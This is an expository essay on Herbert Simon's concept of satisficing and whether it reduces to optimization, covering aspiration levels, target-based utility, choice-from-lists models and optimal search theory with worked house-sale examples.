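# Satisficing and whether it reduces to optimization

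## What Simon meant by satisficing

To satisfice is to look for an option that is good enough and take it, without establishing that it is the best. The American social scientist Herbert Simon (1916–2001) proposed the idea in 1955 and named it a year later. He wanted to replace the then-standard economic account of choice, in which people pick whatever maximizes their utility. Satisficing became the best-known part of what he called bounded rationality, the study of how people, firms and animals choose with limited information and limited ability to calculate.

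Scholars have disagreed for most of the concept's history about whether satisficing is really an alternative to maximizing. Looking for a better option takes time and effort. A maximizer who took that time and effort into account might also stop at a good-enough option, in which case satisficing would be a kind of optimization.

### Utility maximization

Economists use utility to mean a number that measures how much a person values an outcome. To maximize utility is to choose an option that no other available option beats. When outcomes are uncertain, a maximizer compares options by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. For someone whose utility is simply money, this gamble is worth ½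 × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5. A gamble on the same amounts with a two-thirds chance of losing is worth €0, so a maximizer prefers the even one.

The theory can apply to people who never think about such numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a person's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, then some utility function exists for which the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One condition is that the person can rank any two gambles, and the rankings never go in circles. Another is continuity, which means that if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q. The last is independence, which means that mixing the same third gamble into both P and Q, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. These conditions concern only the pattern of a person's choices,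 not the reasoning behind them. According to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), Milton Friedman defended ignoring that reasoning in 1953, arguing that economists may assume people act as if they were maximizing, however unrealistic that is, so long as the predictions are accurate enough.

Simon wanted to know what people actually do, so he asked what a person would need in order to maximize. His own example was someone selling a house. She would need a list of everything she could do, such as selling now, waiting until spring, hiring a real estate agent, or renting the house out and selling later. For each option, she would need every possible outcome and its probability, including every price a buyer might offer and every way a sale might fall through. She would also need a single ordering of all those outcomes, which would require comparing things as different as an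 extra $500, a month's delay and an unpleasant buyer.

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, published in 1955, lists similar demands. He remarked that the scheme has no room for "unanticipated consequences", and reported "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He admitted that his own evidence was also thin. He drew his alternative from "casual empiricism", and allowed that the unconscious might make better decisions than the conscious. The paper is best read as a proposal for a model that had yet to be tested.

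### The parts of the 1955 model

Simon first simplified the payoff. His agent sorts outcomes into two classes, satisfactory (1) and unsatisfactory (0), whereas the classical agent gives every outcome its own utility. The seller settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price, so any price at or above that is satisfactory and any lower price is unsatisfactory. For a game like chess, Simon used three values, one each for a win, a draw and a loss.

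Simon himself raised the obvious objection that although $16,000 and $25,000 may both be satisfactory, a rational seller surely prefers $25,000. He had two replies. The first was that the seller may never face the two offers together, because offers arrive one after another and she has to accept or refuse each before she sees the next. If several come in at once, she takes the highest. The second was that extra money may matter less and less to her as the price rises. Her utility curve then climbs steeply and flattens out, so a step from 0 to 1 approximates it well enough. This second reply keeps the utility function and makes satisficing a rough way of maximizing it, while the first needs no utility function beyond a preference for more money over less.

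With the payoff simplified, Simon's agent can search in two stages. The agent first picks out a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all fall inside that set. Suppose the seller has an offer of $17,000 from a buyer who still needs a bank loan, and another of $15,500 in cash. The first sale could collapse and lose her a month, while the second can only end in a satisfactory price. She takes the cash without estimating the probability that the bank will refuse the loan. The classical max-min rule also does without probabilities, but it requires the agent to find the worst outcome of every available action and choose the action whose worst outcome is best, whereas Simon's agent can stop after finding one action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

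Simon thought that chess players choose many of their moves this way. White, at move 20, has in mind some positions that are clearly won. White picks a move that might lead to one of them, then works through Black's replies. If some reply spoils the win, White drops the move and tries another. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. When he tried the procedure on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. He tried only two positions and called the estimate rough, but a reduction of twenty-two orders of magnitude would still be large if the figures were well off. He said the reduction depends on the player recognizing enough of the positions that are in fact won. Otherwise the player will search for a clear win and not find one.

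Simon compared satisficing with linear programming, then quite a new technique for planning under constraints. Suppose a government is planning a wartime mobilization with a fixed workforce and a fixed capacity for making steel. A plan is feasible if it stays within those limits, and optimal if no other feasible plan yields more. Finding an optimal plan and checking whether a plan is feasible are different computations. Simon suggested turning the goal into one more limit by replacing "make the payoff as large as possible" with the requirement that "the payoff be at least so much". The planner then needs only a feasible plan and doesn't have to find out whether a better one exists. Simon thought this would often be good enough for practical purposes, provided the planner sets the minimum "reasonably". Much of the later argument about satisficing is about that condition.

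#### Several goals and no common scale

So far the seller has cared only about price. But people often want several things and have no settled way of trading one against another. Simon's example was a choice between jobs that differ in salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. He proposed setting a minimum for each and counting an option as satisfactory if it meets all of them.

Psychologists already called such a minimum an aspiration level. Artinger and colleagues trace the term to work by Tamara Dembo in German in 1931 and by Kurt Lewin in English in 1935. An aspiration level is the threshold that separates acceptable options from unacceptable ones, however the agent arrived at it.

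Suppose the seller wants at least $15,000 and at least sixty days to move out. She would reject $18,000 with two weeks' notice but accept $15,500 with ninety days. She can do this without deciding what a day is worth in dollars, which is the method's appeal. Applied strictly, though, the method would also make her refuse $40,000 from a buyer who wants the keys after fifty-nine days. Most people would relax the sixty-day requirement in that case, so the model needs some account of how aspiration levels change.

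#### The first acceptable option, and levels that move

Several options may pass the test, or none may. When several do, Simon supposed that the agent examines options in sequence and takes the first satisfactory one. A chess player who sees a forced checkmate, for example, generally plays it without looking for another. This rule gives only a weak prediction when nobody knows the order in which the agent will examine the options, and Simon conceded that nobody knows it for chess. The prediction is stronger for the house sale, because buyers arrive in a definite order, which settles which acceptable offer comes first.

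Simon let the aspiration level change to handle cases where no option is satisfactory. The level rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find. If the seller's first three callers all offer more than $15,000, she concludes that she has been asking too little and raises her level. If a month goes by and nobody has offered more than $14,200, she lowers it. Lowering the level makes it likely that some option eventually passes, and raising it reduces the number that do. Simon fairly called this a "vague principle", since he gave no formula for how far or how fast the level should move.

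The agent can also keep the level where it is and widen the search. The seller, for example, might advertise in the next town. Simon described agents who tend to widen the search as more persistent.

According to Artinger and colleagues, Simon apparently preferred "best so far" to "good enough" as a summary of satisficing late in life. "Best so far" fits a seller with a fixed aspiration level, since the offer she takes is higher than every offer she refused, but not a seller whose level falls, who may turn down $14,500 in March and accept $14,000 in May.

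### The word and the organism

Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), a companion piece for psychologists to the 1955 paper, which does not use the word. He wrote that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimize, and he described about the simplest creature that could illustrate this. Franks (1994), a biologist who thought his colleagues had overlooked the model, went through it in detail in *Collective Intelligence and Limited Rationality in the Organization of Ant Colonies*.

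The creature lives on a network of branching paths and needs only food, which lies at random junctions. It can see a few junctions ahead. It wanders at random until it sees a meal, goes there, eats, and rests if it has time to spare. Four quantities settle whether it survives until the next meal: the proportion of junctions with food (p), the number of paths leading from each junction (d), the number of moves it can see ahead (v), and the number of moves it can make between meals without starving (H). Each move brings d<sup>v</sup> new junctions into view. Since it needs v moves to reach food on its horizon, it has H − v moves in which to spot some, and its chance of starving is

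(1 − p)<sup>(H − v) × d<sup>v</sup></sup>

If one junction in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead from each junction, and the creature can see three moves ahead, each move reveals 1,000 new junctions. The chance that at least one of them has food is about 9.5 percent. If the creature can search for 100 moves and still reach food in time, it starves only when all 100 moves reveal none, which happens about once in 22,000 times. It would survive only about one time in 100 if it couldn't see ahead and had to find food by landing on it. With sight four moves ahead, its chance of starving would be less than 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>.

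The creature never compares two meals or two routes, and the description includes no utility function. It survives because its needs are modest and its surroundings provide enough food. If food were ten times scarcer, by the same formula it would starve more than a third of the time. The model shows that a very simple rule is enough in some environments, not that satisficing works in general. How well the rule performs depends on the environment as well as the rule itself.

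Biologists have objected that staying alive is the wrong standard. Franks cites a criticism by David Stephens and John Krebs, and grants that over evolutionary time competition should replace merely sufficient behaviour with efficient behaviour. He thinks Simon's main point still holds, because the environment will limit how good any creature's decisions can be. The objection is correct that the model omits competition, since it contains a single animal with no rivals. But competition favours whichever rule does better than the others present, and that rule may be far worse than the best possible one.

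### Why the agent does not just optimize the search

Simon anticipated the economist's objection that the seller could weigh the cost of waiting against the chance of a better offer, and stop when waiting was no longer worthwhile. He wrote that if payoffs and the cost of finding options were measurable in the same units, one could combine them into a single ordering and speak of an optimal degree of persistence. But his central argument was that the agent "does not in general know these costs" and has no set of weights for comparing its several goals.

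The second half of that argument came from something he had seen as a student. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described a field study of Milwaukee's public playgrounds in 1934–5. Two officials ran the playgrounds jointly and could not agree on how to divide the money between upkeep and play supervision. His economics books suggested that they should balance the marginal returns on the two. They did not, and he concluded that they could not, because nobody had any measure of what an extra dollar of either would produce and the two men disagreed about what a playground was for. One saw it as a green space in a crowded city, and the other saw it as a place for children to play together under adult guidance.

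In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) wrote that people accept good-enough options "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice". This argument gives an agent a reason to satisfice only when she lacks the costs and the weights.

Simon conceded in his 1955 paper that satisficing and optimizing were not antithetical, and that an aspiration level may itself be adjusted rationally. In an appendix, he showed that a seller who knows the distribution of future offers can calculate the best acceptance price. His Nobel lecture went a little further, saying that in long-run equilibrium, choosing by aspiration levels that adapt to experience might even be equivalent to optimal choice with search costs taken into account. He thought this equivalence mattered less than the fact that an agent could follow the satisficing procedure, but not the optimizing one, with a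 reasonable amount of calculation.

Simon also used the word more loosely as time went on. The lecture gives an example from a factory planning project, in which a firm wants to smooth out production when sales are uncertain. Solving the full problem requires too much computation. If the planners assume that all costs are quadratic, the best decision rule is linear, and they need only the expected level of sales. Simon counted this as satisficing because a rule that is optimal in the simplified model is at best satisfactory in the real factory. In this looser sense, an agent can satisfice by computing the optimum of a simplified model. Most of the dispute is about the narrower sense from 1955, in which an agent searches until it finds an option that meets its aspiration level and then takes it.

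### Three senses of reduction

Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, quotes an argument that the political scientist Jonathan Bendor called the "hallway syllogism", and that both of them reject. According to this argument, bounded rationality boils down to satisficing, and satisficing is simply a theory of search that takes the costs of computation into account, so bounded rationality is a minor tweak on the theory of optimal search. The second premise is the problem, because calling satisficing "simply" optimal search could mean at least three things, and an argument for one of them may not support the others.

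*Redescription* is the claim that satisficing choices can be represented as maximizing some other utility function or preference. For example, we can give the house seller a utility of 1 for any offer of $15,000 or more and 0 for any lower offer. When she accepts an offer of at least $15,000, no available option has a higher utility. Simon came close to saying this himself when he observed that once the agent in his model has found a satisfactory option, more information cannot improve the choice, because 1 is the highest possible utility.

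*Derivation from costs* is the claim that the satisficing rule is the optimal policy once the costs of search or deliberation are counted. Each week of waiting costs the seller upkeep and interest, and buyers' offers have some real distribution, so some acceptance price would leave her best off on average. The claim holds if her price of $15,000 is that price.

The *process claim* is that the agent herself computes or pursues an optimum when she satisfices. Whether it is true depends on how she arrived at the figure she counts as good enough.

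Suppose the seller chose $15,000 because the house next door sold for that, but the best acceptance price, given the offers she can expect, is $17,000. Redescription holds, because the step function still fits her choices. Derivation from costs fails, because $17,000 would be a better price for her to set. The process claim also fails, because she computed nothing and was not trying to find the best price.

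Suppose instead that $15,000 is the best price, perhaps because sellers on that street have adjusted their expectations over the years until they reached about the right figure. If she copies them, derivation from costs holds but the process claim still fails. Conversely, another seller collects last year's prices and calculates an optimal acceptance price of exactly $15,000. The process claim is true of her because she pursued an optimum, but the market has moved since last year, so her rule is not the optimal policy.

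All of these sellers refuse $14,900 and accept $15,100, so a record of their sales would not show how they differ. That hardly matters for Friedman's purposes, because a theory of what people do as if they were maximizing only has to fit that record. Simon wanted to explain how people decide, and in his Nobel lecture he insisted that researchers could observe this process by following decisions as people made them, second by second if necessary.

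## Satisficing redescribed as maximizing a different utility function

Redescription is the easiest of the three reductions, because it needs only some utility function that fits the satisficer's choices. The step function, which assigns 1 to an acceptable price and 0 to any other, fits the house seller well as long as she hears one offer at a time. It fits less well if two buyers offer $15,500 and $25,000 at the same time. Simon's seller takes the $25,000, but the step function rates the two offers equally.

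Some people's wants have this shape, at least for a short time. A traveller in a casino, for example, might have $20 left and need $40 for the last bus home. If she bets the $20 on red at an American roulette wheel, she has an 18 in 38 chance (47 percent) of ending up with $40. If she bets it on a single number, she has a 1 in 38 chance (less than 3 percent) of ending up with $720. Both bets return about $18.95 on average, but she should bet on red because it is much more likely to get her home.

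Write X for the uncertain amount she will end up with and t for her target. Her expected step utility is

1 × P(X ≥ t) + 0 × P(X < t) = P(X ≥ t)

Maximizing the expectation of a step function therefore means maximizing the probability of reaching the target. The traveller doesn't care how far she overshoots $40, but she can't settle for a bet with decent odds if another has better odds.

### Good-enough odds and the best odds

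Suppose a clinic needs a shipment of vaccine by Friday. Plan A sends it by van for $200 and has a 0.95 chance of getting it there on time. Plan B adds a second lot by chartered plane, which raises the cost to $8,200 and the chance to 0.99. A manager who is content with any plan that has at least a 0.90 chance may take either one, and will probably take whichever she thinks of first. A manager who maximizes expected step utility, with 1 for on time and 0 for late, has to take B because her utility function doesn't include the extra $8,000. She would also drop B for a plan with a 0.991 chance at ten times the price.

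An economist might reply that the manager's utility function should include the money. B is then better only if an extra 0.04 chance of success is worth more than $8,000, which requires an on-time delivery to be worth more than $200,000. This is a sensible way to decide, but the manager has to put a dollar value on the delivery, and Simon's point about the Milwaukee playgrounds was that people often have no such figure. It also turns the argument into a derivation from costs, because if A now comes out best, it does so because B costs too much.

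No utility function defined only on whether the vaccine arrives can fit the manager who is content with 0.90. If she is indifferent between A's 0.95 chance of success and B's 0.99, then success and failure must have the same utility for her, and she should be just as happy with a plan that is certain to fail. Her preferences also break the independence condition. Suppose there is a 6 percent chance that a strike at the warehouse will stop any shipment. The chance of success falls to about 0.89 under A and 0.93 under B, so she now rejects A and accepts B. Adding the same risk to both plans has turned her indifference into a preference, which violates independence. Karl Borch, a Norwegian insurance economist, had already observed that no expected utility function can represent a fixed acceptable probability.

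We can still give the manager a utility function that assigns 1 to every *plan* with at least a 0.90 chance and 0 to every other plan, and she maximizes it whenever she picks an acceptable plan. But this function is no longer an expected utility, and writing it down requires no insight into the manager. By the same method, any choice anyone makes maximizes a function that assigns 1 to the option chosen and 0 to everything else.

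### When the target is uncertain

The step function requires a known target, but people often don't know exactly how much is enough. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, mention companies that try to meet their customers' requirements without knowing exactly what those are, and individuals who want to be successful but can't say what mix of money and leisure would count as success. They replace the known target t with an uncertain one, T, and credit Borch (1968) with a closely related approach.

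Suppose the house seller needs the money for her next house, whose price is not yet settled. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance she will need $14,000, a 30 percent chance she will need $16,000, and a 20 percent chance she will need $20,000. An offer of $15,000 then has a 0.5 chance of being enough, $17,000 has a 0.8 chance, and $20,000 is certain to be enough. Now one buyer offers a firm $17,000, and another will pay either $20,000 or $15,000, with equal probability, depending on a survey. The second offer averages $17,500, but its chance of being enough is only ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75, so she should take the firm $17,000.

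That sum is also an expected utility calculation. Let U(x) stand for the probability that x is enough, P(T ≤ x). If the target is statistically independent of the price, then, adding over all the possible prices x,

P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(X = x) × P(T ≤ x) = Σ P(X = x) × U(x) = E[U(X)]

So anyone who maximizes the chance of reaching an uncertain target also maximizes an expected utility. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, showed that the converse holds for any bounded, continuous utility function U that increases with money. Rescaling U to run from 0 to 1 doesn't change which of two gambles has the higher expected utility. The rescaled U has all the properties of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is at most x. One can therefore treat U as the distribution of a target T that is independent of X, and by the equation,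 the expected utility of X is the probability that X reaches T.

The translation gives a new account of some familiar attitudes to risk. Economists usually describe a risk-averse person as someone for whom each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. In terms of targets, an extra dollar matters to her only if it carries her past the target, and she thinks low targets are more likely than high ones. Psychologists have often found that a person's utility curve is steepest around their present wealth, which corresponds to a target that is probably close to what they already have.

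Bordley and LiCalzi proved the equivalence under the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which the probabilities are the agent's own. They concluded that there is "no way to tell" whether someone who obeys these axioms is maximizing expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target. Both agents in the theorem are maximizers, so it does not prove that satisficing and maximizing are the same thing. Bordley and LiCalzi themselves say that they are keeping the optimizing principle and changing only the language. The theorem does not cover a seller who accepts the first offer with at least a 0.7 chance of being enough.

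It is also doubtful that T always corresponds to something the agent has in mind. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggested that T might be the value of walking away from the decision, a threshold the agent is unsure of, or the prize someone in her position could fairly expect, but they found none of these completely convincing.

The translation has limits even between maximizers. Suppose the seller will buy her next house in the same town, where she will need $17,000 if the housing market booms and $13,000 if it slumps, and the two are equally likely. One buyer offers $18,000 in a boom and $14,000 in a slump, which is always enough. Another offers $14,000 in a boom and $18,000 in a slump, which is enough only in a slump. Each offer pays $18,000 half the time and $14,000 half the time, so every utility function of price alone rates them equally, although the first is twice as likely to meet her needs.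 The independence assumption fails because her target and the offers both depend on the market. Bordley and LiCalzi, who use the example of two share portfolios under high and low inflation, suggest that the agent set a separate target for each state of the world.

A target that moves with the offer can sometimes be treated as fixed. Suppose the seller's target is $15,000 but moves halfway towards the offer she is considering. An offer of $17,000 raises the target to $16,000 and still passes, while an offer of $14,000 lowers it to $14,500 and still fails. She accepts exactly the offers she would have accepted with a fixed target of $15,000. This doesn't apply to Simon's seller, whose target moves in response to offers she has already turned down.

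Another difficulty is that the equivalence holds for a single attribute such as money but not always for several, according to *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*. Suppose a seller wants a high price and a long time to move out, and assigns a utility of 0.8 to getting either one alone, 1 to getting both and 0 to getting neither. If these utilities were the chances of meeting an uncertain minimum on both counts, a low price would have a 0.8 chance of being enough, and so would a short notice period. Both would then be enough at least 60 percent of the time, so a low price with short notice would have a utility of at least 0.6, not 0.

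### What choices can reveal

So far the agent has compared all her options at once. Simon's agent looks at them in sequence, so a redescription must also account for their order. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant 2006) defines a satisficer as someone who takes the first option on a list that meets her threshold, or the last option if none does. Suppose the house seller's threshold is $15,000 and four buyers always call on her in the same order, though on any occasion some may have dropped out. The last column gives a utility function that reproduces all her choices.

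| Order of calling | Buyer | Offer | Constructed utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adams | $14,000 | 1 |
| 2 | Baker | $15,500 | 4 |
| 3 | Clark | $14,500 | 2 |
| 4 | Dunn | $17,000 | 3 |

A utility function that matches the seller's choices ranks the acceptable offers in order of arrival, followed by the unacceptable ones in reverse order. She sells to Baker whenever he calls, to Dunn if Baker has dropped out, and to Clark if only Adams and Clark remain. Someone who knew which buyers were in the market each time, and whom she sold to, would find her choices consistent.

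Yet the constructed utility ranks Baker's $15,500 above Dunn's $17,000, a preference the seller doesn't have. She sold to Baker before Dunn had a chance to call, and if Dunn called first next spring, she would sell to him. The ranking depends on the order of the calls, so it no longer matches her choices when that order changes.

Rubinstein and Salant's own representation avoids this. It puts all satisfactory options in one class and all unsatisfactory ones in a lower class, and breaks ties by taking the first satisfactory option or, if there are none, the last unsatisfactory one. This works for any order. It also has some content, because not every simple rule can be represented this way. The rule must give the same result if one splits the list in two, chooses from each part, and then chooses between the winners. A seller who holds out while offers rise and goes back to the previous one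 as soon as they fall does not meet this condition. Faced with $15,000, $14,000 and $17,000, she takes the $15,000. If she chose from the last two separately, she would get $17,000, which she would then prefer to the $15,000. No ranking with first-or-last tie-breaks describes her. One does describe the satisficer, but the ranking does not determine whether she takes $15,500 or $17,000. That depends on the tie-break, which only restates her search rule.

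An observer who can't see the search order can infer even less. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from “Neuroeconomic” Data*, consider a person who searches for a while, stops, and takes the best option found so far. If she picks x over y on Monday and y over x on Tuesday, she may not have noticed x on Tuesday. A model like this fits any record of final choices.

Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, proved a similar result for satisficing. The satisficing model perfectly fits any record of how often a person picks each option if we assume that every option is good enough and that she looks at each option first exactly as often as she picks it.

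They got a testable model by assuming that every option has some chance of being looked at first and that no two options are equally good. A person must then sometimes choose any option that is good enough, whatever the alternatives. Suppose someone always picks a over b but splits evenly between b and c. The even split means that b is good enough, so they should sometimes pick b over a because they saw b first. They never do, so the model doesn't fit their choices. But choices that pass this test fit equally well with an agent who examines every option, is indifferent among the top ones, and picks one of those at random.

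Final choices therefore can't show that a satisficer is really a maximizer, or the reverse. Aguiar and colleagues point out that ordinary utility maximization is the limiting case of their satisficing model in which only the best option is good enough. If a reduction only had to fit the choices, maximizing would reduce to satisficing too. To separate the two, researchers need to see some of the search itself, which is why Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing*, paid people to mark their current favourite while they were still deciding.

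### From "can be represented" to "is maximizing"

A utility function that fits a person's choices doesn't show that the person decides by maximizing it. Mongin (2000) points out in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* that the standard theorem linking preferences to utility establishes only that such a function exists. Whether the person actually maximizes it is a separate question, and Mongin complains that economists generally take the answer for granted.

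Mongin also objects to treating the theorist's inferences as the agent's. Suppose a job candidate would take either a prestigious post with low pay or a middling post with average pay, and would also take either the middling post or a humble one with high pay. A theorist who assumes transitive preferences will infer that the candidate is indifferent between the prestigious post and the humble one, but the candidate may be unable to compare those two. Mongin argues that people are in some sense committed by their choices, but it's hard to see how they could be committed by what an observer deduces from those choices.

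Friedman's as-if defence avoids all of these problems by dropping the claim about process and requiring only accurate predictions. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer make a more recent version of the argument, which Caplin and Dean report and try to answer. According to Gul and Pesendorfer, if two models of choice predict different choices, economists can use ordinary choice data to tell them apart; otherwise, economists have no reason to care which is right.

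The argument that satisficing is maximizing a different utility function is a good one when the two models predict the same choices in every case, and sometimes they nearly do. *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions* (2008) shows that consumers who choose by working down a checklist of desirable properties behave almost exactly like utility maximizers. Someone who only wants to forecast their purchases can use whichever description is more convenient.

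But models often agree only on the choices observed so far. The table of four buyers predicts the seller's behaviour without error until the buyers call in a new order, and then it fails. An economist who knows that the seller takes the first acceptable offer can predict the new sale, while one who knows only the utility function has to construct another after the prediction fails. Simon argued along these lines in 1959, in a passage that Artinger and colleagues quote. If an organism has adapted perfectly, its goals and its environment are enough to predict what it will do, but in the short run, or when conditions are changing quickly, one also has to know how it adapts.

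The process may matter in ordinary cases. Salant measured the complexity of a choice rule by the number of internal states a simple machine would need to carry it out. He proved that every rule less complex than utility maximization produces framing effects, in which the way the options are presented changes the choice. Caplin and Dean apply a similar idea to people's tendency to stick with what they already have. An employee who stays in her firm's default pension plan may prefer it, or she may have looked at it first and found it good enough. Listing another plan first could change her choice if she is satisficing, but should make no difference if she prefers the default.

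## When search is costly, the best rule can be a threshold

Deriving the seller's threshold from costs can explain why it is $15,000 instead of $12,000 or $20,000. A utility function that fits her choices does not explain this. Simon gave the first such derivation in the appendix to his 1955 paper. In his model, the seller sets an acceptance price each day. If no offer exceeds it, she keeps the house and sets a new price the next day. She knows how likely every offer is on every future day, and she wants the highest sale price on average. Simon showed that her best acceptance price on any day equals the price she can expect if the house stays unsold that day and she sets all her later acceptance prices optimally. That expected price is what she gives up by accepting an offer now.

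She can find these prices by working backwards from the last day. Suppose she has to sell within three weeks, and each week's best offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000. In the third week she must take whatever she is offered, which is $15,000 on average, so in the second week she should accept anything above $15,000. Half the time the second week's offer is $16,000 or $18,000, which is $17,000 on average, and half the time she goes on to the third week. A house still unsold at the start of the second week is therefore worth ½ × 17,000 + ½ × 15,000 = $16,000 to her, and that is her acceptance price for the first week.

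Simon's seller needs some reason not to hold out forever. Simon gave her a final day on which she is certain to sell, and mentioned falling prices and a high interest rate as alternatives. Later economists who took up the problem mostly assumed instead that each new offer costs something to get.

### Stigler and McCall

Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961) starts from the fact that sellers ask different prices for the same thing. For example, 27 Chicago dealers quoted prices between $2,350 and $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet in February 1959. To find a low price, a buyer has to canvass several sellers, which Stigler called "search". In his simplest example, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who visits one seller pays $2.50 on average. The lowest price found averages $2.25 after two visits and $2.125 after three. Each extra visit saves half as much as the one before,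 so the buyer should add visits until the next one would cost more than it saves. If a visit costs 10 cents, the buyer should visit three sellers.

This buyer chooses a number of visits in advance and has no aspiration level. Someone who found a price of $2 at the first shop would still pay to visit two more, even though no shop charges less. In *Economics of Information and Job Search*, McCall (1970) instead let the searcher decide after each offer. His searcher is an unemployed worker who gets one job offer per period, at a fixed cost, and knows the distribution of wages for people with the same skills. McCall showed that the worker should reject every offer below a single critical number and accept any offer above it. Economists call this number a reservation wage for jobs and a reservation price for goods; "reservation value" covers both.

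McCall used the rule to explain why people might rationally stay unemployed for a while, and why some stop looking altogether. If a worker's reservation value is lower than what the worker gets from not working, the worker does best not to search. A worker who does search takes the first offer that meets the threshold, as Simon's satisficer does.

### The reservation value

Suppose the house seller's offers are independent draws from a known distribution F, and each one costs her c. She has an offer of y and is wondering whether to pay for one more. If the new offer, x, is higher, she gains x − y. If it is lower, she gains nothing and takes y. The gain she can expect is the average of x − y over all the offers above y, weighted by their probabilities. This gain shrinks as y rises, because fewer offers beat a high y and those that do beat it by less. At some value r it exactly equals the cost:

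c = ∫<sub>r</sub><sup>∞</sup> (x − r) dF(x)

If her offer is below r, one more draw is worth its cost. If it is above r, one more draw is not.

So far the seller has only compared stopping now with stopping after one more offer. The same r is also the right threshold when she can go on searching as long as she likes. Let V be the amount she can expect to net from the best possible search, starting from nothing. When she refuses an offer, she is back at the start, with the same distribution and the same costs ahead of her, and the money she has already spent is gone either way. She should therefore accept an offer if it is at least V and refuse it otherwise. Each draw costs her c and leaves her with either x or V, whichever is larger, so

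V = −c + E[max(x, V)]

Moving V and c to opposite sides gives c = E[max(x, V) − V], which is the same as ∫<sub>V</sub><sup>∞</sup> (x − V) dF(x). This is the equation for r, with V in place of r. Since only one number satisfies it, V = r. The reservation value is therefore also her expected payoff after all search costs. That makes sense because an offer of exactly r leaves her indifferent between stopping and going on, so going on must also be worth r.

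McMillan and Rothschild (1994) explain in *Search* that the best threshold stays constant because the seller faces the same prospects after refusing twenty offers as she did on the first day. She therefore never wants to go back to an offer she has refused, so it makes no difference whether old offers stay open.

#### A worked example

Suppose every offer is at least $10,000, and the amount above $10,000 follows an exponential distribution with an average of $4,000. Modest offers are then common and very high ones are rare. In thousands of dollars, the chance that an offer is more than x above $10,000 is e<sup>−0.25x</sup>. (Caplin and colleagues used a distribution with the same rate, in single dollars and cut off at $35, for the prizes in their experiment.) The integral works out to 4e<sup>−0.25r</sup>, so

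r = −ln(0.25c) / 0.25

If each offer takes a week and costs the seller $500 in upkeep and interest, c is 0.50 and r is about 8.3, so her best acceptance price is about $18,300. One offer in eight is that high, so she can expect to wait eight weeks.

With this distribution, offers above any threshold exceed it by $4,000 on average, so we can easily calculate how well other acceptance prices would do.

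| Acceptance price | Expected weeks | Average sale price | Average search cost | Average net amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (takes the first offer) | 1 | $14,000 | $500 | $13,500 |
| $15,000 | 3.5 | $19,000 | $1,700 | $17,300 |
| $18,300 | 8 | $22,300 | $4,000 | $18,300 |
| $22,000 | 20 | $26,000 | $10,000 | $16,000 |

An acceptance price of $15,000 is $3,300 too low and costs her about $1,000 on average. A price of $22,000 is $3,700 too high and costs her more than twice as much, because the expected wait grows faster and faster as the threshold rises. Smaller errors cost her little, since any acceptance price between $16,500 and $20,000 nets her within about $400 of the best possible amount.

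Now suppose she can collect offers for $5 each. With c at 0.005, r is about 26.7, so she should hold out for about $36,700 and expect to go through 800 offers. She would expect to spend 800 × $5 = $4,000 on search, the same as before, so the whole benefit of cheaper search comes as a higher price. If she kept the $18,300 threshold, which was optimal when offers cost $500, she would net about $22,300, more than $14,000 less than with the new threshold.

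The spread of the offers matters as well as their average. If every buyer offered exactly $14,000, the seller would take the first offer and net $13,500. When offers vary around the same average, she nets $18,300, because she can refuse the low ones and wait for a high one. McMillan and Rothschild give the general result that a wider spread with the same average raises the reservation value.

### Options that differ

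In McCall's model, every draw comes from the same distribution at the same cost. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved the problem for options that differ in both. Each option is a closed box with its own opening cost, delay and distribution of prizes. The searcher, Pandora, can open the boxes in any order and keeps only the best prize she finds.

His main example is a firm that could develop one or both of two cheaper production processes but would use only the better one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 10 percent per period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and developing omega alone is worth 19.7. Alpha is also cheaper to develop, quicker and safer. Yet the firm should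 develop omega first, because the best plan that starts with omega is worth 56.3 and the best plan that starts with alpha is worth 55.9.

The firm gains by trying omega first because it can stop if omega succeeds and still try alpha if omega fails. If it starts with alpha and saves only 55, it will want to try omega anyway. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) attributes the advantage to information, since the searcher learns more about what to do next by opening the riskier box first.

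Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation value, which is the value of a prize in hand that would leave Pandora indifferent between keeping it and opening that one box. Omega's is 58.0 and alpha's is 55.8. She should always open the closed box with the highest reservation value, and stop as soon as her best prize so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. Her threshold falls as she goes on because she opens the most promising boxes first. She could have written down the whole sequence of thresholds before she started, so she isn't lowering her aspirations out of disappointment, as Simon's seller does, though it might look that way to an observer.

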